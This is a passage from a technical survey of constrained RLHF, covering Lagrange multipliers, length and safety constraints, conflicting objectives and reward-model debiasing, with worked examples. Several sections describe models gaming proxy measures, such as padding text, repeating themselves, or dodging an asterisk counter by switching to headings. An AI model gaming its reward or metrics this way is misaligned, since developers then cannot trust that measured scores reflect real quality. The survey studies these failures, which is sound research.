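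CGPO beat PPO by 7.4% on AlpacaEval 2 (general chat), 12.5% on Arena-Hard and 5% on HumanEval (coding). PPO's coding scores fell sharply partway through training, while CGPO's kept improving. The policy-gradient version of CGPO also had the lowest rate of false refusals among the methods compared. These gains come from the whole design, which also gives each type of task its own reward model and training settings.

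### When thresholds conflict

With several constraints, each has its own multiplier, and the policy trains on all the constraints together. The multipliers can settle if some policy satisfies every constraint. Otherwise, at least one constraint stays violated and its multiplier keeps growing.

Suppose a developer wants helpfulness h and safety s to average at least 0.8 each, but the available policies satisfy h² + s² ≤ 1. No policy can meet both targets, so both multipliers grow without bound and any other training objective eventually stops mattering. If the policy always responds optimally and the dual step sizes are equal, both scores approach 0.71. If the step size for helpfulness is four times as large, helpfulness approaches 0.76 and safety 0.65. The step sizes therefore determine the final compromise, even though nobody chose them for that purpose. If both targets were achievable,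 the step sizes would affect only how training reaches the solution.

A cap on each multiplier stops the growth, but training then effectively uses fixed weights equal to the caps. Girgis and colleagues' method instead normalizes the weights on the reward and the constraints to sum to 1, so raising one lowers the rest. A constraint with an unreachable limit can therefore take weight from one whose limit training could have met. Suppose the reward and two constraints start with a third each, and the first constraint's unnormalized multiplier rises by 2. Its weight becomes 0.79, and the other two fall to 0.11 each.

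Exact targets conflict more easily than floors. A policy that scores high on both METEOR and intent satisfies a high floor on METEOR and a low floor on intent. It would miss an exact intent target set at that low value, and if the two scores are correlated, there may be no policy that meets exact targets for both. Exact targets for word count and number of bullet points could conflict in the same way if long answers nearly always contain more bullets.

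Xu and colleagues avoid some conflicts between safety and helpfulness by sorting prompts. A safety reward model scores responses to requests with harmful intent, and a helpfulness model scores responses to all other chat, so no response has to satisfy both. The method still adds the gradients from different tasks using fixed weights, so some trade-offs remain.

Objectives can also interfere with each other when all of them are achievable. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, trained models for accuracy, conciseness and clarity with nine existing methods of combining objectives, including a Lagrangian primal-dual method. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, eight of the nine methods improved conciseness and clarity but reduced accuracy, and the model trained with the ninth failed to learn. On Qwen3-1.7B, seven of the nine methods, including the Lagrangian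 one, improved all three objectives.

They trace the interference to a simple rule. For a small policy update, the change in objective m is proportional to

Cov(r_m, s),

where s is the combined score and the covariance is over responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. Suppose s is accuracy plus w times conciseness, the variance of accuracy is 0.25 and its covariance with conciseness is −0.1. Accuracy then improves as long as 0.25 − 0.1w is positive, so w must be below 2.5. If the model later gets most answers right, the variance might fall to 0.09 and the covariance to −0.06. The limit on w is then 1.5, and a weight of 2 that used to be harmless starts to reduce accuracy.

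Lu and Jiang's remedy, COVER, raises an objective's weight when this covariance falls below a set value. Because the covariance predicts the next change, COVER can react before accuracy has dropped far, much like the derivative term in a PID controller. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy fell 10.1 percentage points from its peak with COVER, compared with 14.9 points with fixed weights, and final accuracy was 43.5% rather than 35.8%. COVER slows a decline but can't hold accuracy at a chosen level, because it has no threshold for accuracy itself.

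### Stricter requirements than a final average

Several successors to Safe RLHF keep its reward and cost scores but change the requirement. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF doesn't guarantee how likely the trained model is to meet the cost limit, and replaces the constraint on average cost with one that must hold with high probability. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model's weights unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates text.

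Oscillation matters more if people interact with the model during training. Training may pass through many unsafe policies before reaching a safe one, and collecting human feedback exposes people to them. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) requires every policy used in training to satisfy all the harmlessness constraints, including the slightly altered copies run to estimate gradients. It uses an interior-point method, which approaches limits from the permitted side as a log barrier does, and proves that the policies meet this requirement with high probability.

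## What a constraint on a measured average leaves uncontrolled

A multiplier responds only to the batch average of the attribute it constrains. Average length, for example, can match its target exactly while responses to particular prompts get much longer or shorter. The average also carries no information about quality or about attributes that nobody measures.

### Drift that cancels out

Suppose half the prompts ask for explanations and half ask for simple facts. The reference model averages 300 tokens on explanations and 150 on facts. Lengths within each type follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 50 tokens, and the KL coefficient β is 0.1. The reward model adds 0.004 per token to the reward for explanations, while length has no effect on the reward for factual answers.

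Under the optimal policy, a net reward of k per token shifts such a bell curve by k·50²/β tokens, so explanations grow by 100 tokens without a constraint. Holding the overall average at 225 requires λ = 0.002, which leaves a net reward of 0.002 per token on explanations and −0.002 on facts.

| Training | Explanations | Facts | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 300 | 150 | 225 |
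| No constraint | 400 | 150 | 275 |
| Overall average held at 225 | 350 | 100 | 225 |
| Separate target for each type | 300 | 150 | 225 |

The single constraint halves the drift on explanations but creates an equal drift on facts, even though the measured violation is zero. If 80% of users' prompts ask for explanations, the trained model averages 300 tokens across all prompts, compared with 270 for the reference model. In tests, a changed mix of prompts also helped push length-constrained models over their budgets.

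Whether this is a fault depends on why longer explanations earn more reward. If they are better, the developer should want the uneven result. Liu and colleagues gave LACONIC an average budget for this reason. If the reward model is merely biased, the constraint removes useful words from factual answers to make room for padding in explanations.

The last row of the table needs two multipliers, 0.004 for explanations and zero for facts. This is easy if a program can sort the prompts, but each average is then computed from half as many responses. Another option is to limit the average squared difference between a response's length and the reference model's average for the same prompt. Shifts in opposite directions then add up instead of cancelling. In the example, this quantity starts at 2,500 and doubles under the single constraint. A policy could still offset some drift by making its lengths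 more uniform.

*LEAD* (Wei, Li et al., 2026) sets a target for each prompt, equal to the mean length of the model's current correct answers, and gives responses more reward the closer they come to it. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 53.4% on five mathematics benchmarks with 3,714 tokens per response. The strongest competing method, which applies one length penalty to all correct answers, scored 50.7% with 2,647 tokens. LEAD used 40% more tokens, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better at equal length. Its targets also change with the model, so they don't tie length to a level the developer chose. The developer could do that by fixing each target at the reference model's average for that prompt.

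### Limits on single responses and on the tail

Cancellation is more serious when the attribute is harmfulness. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of two responses with costs of −10 and 5. Their average of −2.5 satisfies Safe RLHF's limit of zero, although the second response is harmful. In one experiment, the starting model already met the average limit while nearly half its responses were unsafe, and training under that limit did not make it safer.

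Peng and colleagues' remedy, RePO, ignores negative costs. It trains the policy on reward alone for safe responses and adds a penalty with weight λ for unsafe ones. They don't consider λ a Lagrange multiplier, because it grows with the average of max(0, cost) and never falls. RePO suits a limit that every response should respect, but it can't hold an average at an intermediate level.

| Starting model | Training | Average cost | Safe responses |
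|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.2 | 44.0% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.5 | 90.6% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.9 | 96.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 7.5 | 41.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.9 | 76.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | RePO | −12.4 | 91.5% |

The Alpaca rows are the most informative because Safe RLHF and RePO reached similar averages, but Safe RLHF left more than twice as many unsafe responses. The shares in the table come from the cost model used in training. GPT-4 judged 51% of the Safe RLHF model's responses safe and 72% of the RePO model's. Part of the difference may have other causes, since the Safe RLHF model was one its developers had already released.

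*Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) gives each training example its own multiplier. On a task that ranks search results, the constrained quantity averaged over the worst 5% of test examples was 2.4 with individual multipliers, 120 with a single learned multiplier and 105 with a fixed penalty. On a safety task, the averages were 0.09, 0.31 and 0.32, in the same order. Neither a tighter limit on the average nor a larger fixed penalty removed the largest violations in the ranking task.

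Individual multipliers also gave a better average objective on both tasks. Stricter constraints can't improve the optimum, so the runs with one multiplier probably did not reach their optimum.

These experiments used supervised fine-tuning, and a separate multiplier for each prompt would be harder to learn in RL. With two passes through 40,000 prompts, each multiplier would be updated only twice, each time based on perhaps eight sampled responses. Some prompts may also have limits that no good answer can meet. Hounie and colleagues allow each limit to loosen, with a quadratic penalty. Pandit and colleagues constrained the average because enforcing a limit on every response means optimizing against the worst case, which they consider brittle.

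A limit on a quantile is a milder requirement, and an ordinary multiplier can enforce it. Keeping at least 95% of responses within 500 tokens is the same as requiring E[g] ≤ 0.05, where g is 1 for a longer response and 0 otherwise. But this g treats responses of 501 and 5,000 tokens alike. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average over the worst fraction of responses, so it also reflects how bad they are. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version of RLHF that maximizes the average reward over the worst responses.

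Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, constrain the whole distribution of costs. Let Q(p) be the cost that a share p of responses stay at or below. They require

∫ w(p) · max(0, Q_ref(p) − Q_π(p)) dp ≥ κ,

where the weights w set how much each part of the distribution counts. If the trained policy is at least as safe as the reference model at every p, equal weights reduce the integral to the fall in average cost. The method then adds nothing to an average constraint, and the results agree. With three runs each, 92% of responses were safe with equal weights and 93% with Safe RLHF. Putting all the weight on the costliest responses raised the share to 97%, but that version won fewer comparisons on helpfulness. The formula counts only improvements, so it doesn't by itself prevent part of the distribution from getting worse.

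Response lengths for individual prompts can change even when the overall distribution doesn't. In the earlier example, if factual answers grew to 300 tokens and explanations shrank to 150, the distribution of lengths would stay the same.

### When length carries quality

In the first four-response example, length and quality were unrelated in the reference model, so the constraint left quality unchanged. Suppose instead that good responses tend to be long. The reward is 1 for a good response, regardless of length, and β = 1.

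| Response | Reference model | Trained, no constraint | Trained, average held at 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, good | 0.400 | 0.585 | 0.458 |
| Long, poor | 0.100 | 0.054 | 0.042 |
| Short, good | 0.100 | 0.146 | 0.202 |
| Short, poor | 0.400 | 0.215 | 0.298 |
| P(good) | 0.500 | 0.731 | 0.660 |
| Average tokens | 200 | 228 | 200 |

Without the constraint, average response length rises to 228 tokens, although length is not part of the reward. Holding the average at 200 requires λ = 0.28 per 100 tokens and loses 31% of the gain in quality. With or without the constraint, 92% of long responses and 40% of short ones are good, so the constraint changes only how often the policy writes long or short responses.

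If good responses tend to be short instead, the same numbers apply with the lengths swapped. Training cuts the average to 172 tokens, and an exact target of 200 requires λ = −0.28, a length bonus that brings back long, poor responses. An upper limit of 200 would not have reduced quality, because an average of 172 already satisfies it.

Reasoning models often resemble this second case. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (Feng, Kempe and colleagues, 2025) collected 16 solutions per question from each of ten models and compared only solutions to the same question. In most models, shorter solutions were more often correct, especially on harder mathematics questions. *OpenThoughts* (2025) reports that choosing the shortest of several answers beat choosing the longest by 7 to 11 percentage points for most models on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

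Shortening a solution doesn't necessarily improve it. Feng and colleagues found that the share of steps in abandoned attempts predicted correctness better than length did. When they deleted failed attempts from incorrect solutions and let the model continue, accuracy rose substantially. Long solutions are wrong more often, probably in part because they contain more failed attempts, so a length penalty helps only while it removes those attempts.

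*To Think or Not to Think* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that accuracy depended on response length mainly for questions that Qwen3 models solved between 25% and 75% of the time. On these, accuracy peaked near the average length of the correct solutions and fell when responses were shorter or longer. Harder questions also usually need longer answers, and *LSPO* (Chen, Koenig and Dilkina, 2025) treats a prompt's average response length as a sign of how difficult it is for the model. One average over all prompts mixes the effect of length on a given question with differences in difficulty between questions.

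CARE, a method from He and colleagues, sets the direction of the length term separately for each question. It splits the responses into a shorter half and a longer half, then rewards length if the longer half is more accurate, penalizes it if the shorter half is, and does neither if they tie. The signal is noisy for a single question. With eight responses, four of them correct, the halves differ in accuracy about 49% of the time even if length is unrelated to accuracy. These errors are equally likely to favor longer or shorter responses, so they should largely average out across questions. CARE improved on GRPO by up to 4 percentage points, but it has no length target.

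The correlation between length and correctness also changes during training. *Implicit Compression Regularization* (2026) tracked it under two length penalties, each at three strengths. It was negative early on and weakened as training continued, so shortening responses later brought less benefit. A length target can therefore become outdated during a run, as a fixed coefficient can. When the reward is correctness, a rising λ is a warning, because it means extra tokens have become more valuable.

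Outside reasoning, people may also have a preferred range of output lengths. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), participants who used a language model's output to answer questions were more accurate with medium-length outputs than with short ones, while long outputs gave no comparable benefit. For a chatbot, this is better evidence for targeting a band of lengths than for targeting the reference model's average, which is convenient but not necessarily a good length.

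### Whether pressure moves to other attributes

Lamparth and colleagues call it "reward bias substitution" when correcting one bias strengthens another. This happens only when the reward model relies on several correlated attributes that each carry some signal about quality. Their length penalty increased stated confidence, which is the clearest measurement of a side effect. No one seems to have published measurements of whether holding length at a target makes a model use more lists or bold text.

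The optimal policy under a KL penalty at least predicts the direction. When λ rises on an attribute g, the average of another attribute h changes at the rate

−Cov(g, h)/β,

where the covariance is over responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. If answers with lists tend to be longer, a length penalty reduces lists as well. If lists tend to replace longer prose, it increases them. A developer can estimate the covariance from the reference model's responses before training, although it may change as the policy does.

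The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists repeated statements, complex formatting and empty phrases among the ways models pad their text. Where formatting is padding, it tends to increase with length, so a limit on length should reduce both. A limit strict enough to force the model into terse fragments could instead increase formatting.

When g and h are unrelated, constraining g does not affect h if β is fixed, but it does if β adapts to hold KL divergence at a target. Suppose half the reference model's answers are long and, independently, half have bullets, and the reward model adds 0.1 for each. At β = 0.1, training raises both shares to 73%. If a constraint then returns the share of long answers to 50%, the KL divergence falls by half. The KL controller lowers β to about 0.066 to bring the divergence back to its target, which raises the share of answers with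 bullets to 82%. Adding a length constraint to such a run should therefore make other rewarded attributes more common.

### When the score is on target but the attribute is not

Even an exact token count can fail to measure what the developer wanted. He and colleagues rewarded models for longer reasoning, and the models wrote more, but later in training the extra length came with more repetition rather than deeper reasoning. Simple formatting counters can have the same problem. If a program counts asterisks to detect bold type, a model can meet the target by switching to headings or capital letters.

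Learned scores for tone or quality add their own errors. Moskovitz and colleagues note that too much optimization against a reward model can produce, for example, wordy answers and invented information that give an impression of expertise. Their proxy points mark where this optimization starts to do harm, but the outputs can also drift without moving a score off its target.

Suppose a tone score equals the true tone plus an independent error, both following bell curves, and the reward favours the tone but not the error. The multiplier penalizes the two equally. The policy can therefore keep some of the extra tone and compensate by choosing responses whose tone the scorer underestimates. With the score exactly on target, the fraction of the original drift that remains is

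1 − ρ²,

where ρ is the correlation between the score and the true tone among responses to the same prompt. A scorer with a correlation of 0.8 leaves 36% of the drift, and one with a correlation of 0.5 leaves 75%. This is optimistic, because it assumes that the scorer stays equally accurate on the new kinds of text that training produces. A better controller can't fix the problem, since the violation it receives is zero. The developer needs a second measurement that doesn't feed into training, such as occasional human ratings.

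### Removing the preference from the reward model

The rival approach is to stop the reward model from favouring the attribute. *ODIN* (2024) was an early attempt to separate length from the rest of the reward. *RRM* (2024) changed the training data so that chosen and rejected answers had more similar lengths. Policies trained with the resulting reward model wrote shorter responses than policies trained with an ordinary one.

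Later methods differ mainly in how they identify the unwanted part of the score. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains a small model to learn how reward varies with length, because earlier corrections often assumed a straight line. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) separates the reward model's internal features into those that should affect quality and those that shouldn't. The paper reports scores that depend much less on length and on agreement with the user. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* adjusts neurons linked to five chosen biases while the model scores an answer, without changing how the model is trained. Finding those neurons requires a small validation set and some tuning, and it is unclear whether the method works for other biases.

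The corrections are often partial. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) lowered the correlation between length and reward from 0.533 to 0.468, the best result among the methods it compared. A policy trained on that reward can still get a higher reward by writing more, although part of the remaining correlation may reflect real quality. Corrections can also fail on new data. When Fein and colleagues applied a length correction to one reward model and tested it on RewardBench 2, a benchmark outside the correction's training data, the correlation rose from 0.369 to 0.441.

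The correlated example compares a perfect correction with a constraint. The biased reward below adds 1 for a long response, as in the earlier version.

| Reward | Constraint | P(good) | Average tokens | λ per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased | None | 0.828 | 266 | – |
| Corrected | None | 0.731 | 228 | – |
| Biased | Average of 200 | 0.660 | 200 | 0.78 |
| Corrected | Average of 200 | 0.660 | 200 | 0.28 |

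Correcting the reward removes the length bias but still lets length rise with quality. The constraint stops that rise and gives the same policy with either reward, because λ adjusts to cancel the length bonus. Without the constraint, the biased reward produces the most good responses because length correlates with quality here, which helps explain why length bias is hard to remove. However, the policy moves further from the reference model to produce them.

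A corrected reward suits a developer who wants each answer to be as long as it needs to be and has no target length. If the developer cares about the length itself, for cost or for a consistent style, a constraint fits better. Only the constraint applies when a program checks the answers, because there is then no reward model to correct.

The two approaches should also work together. A single λ can cancel a bias only if each extra token earns the same bonus on every prompt. In the example with explanations and facts, the bonus applied to only one type of prompt, so the constraint shortened responses to the other type. Correcting the reward model first would have removed the bonus where it occurred, and responses to both types would have kept their original lengths with λ at zero. If the correction removed only half the bonus, λ would settle at 0.001 and response lengths for each type would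 change by 25 tokens instead of 50.
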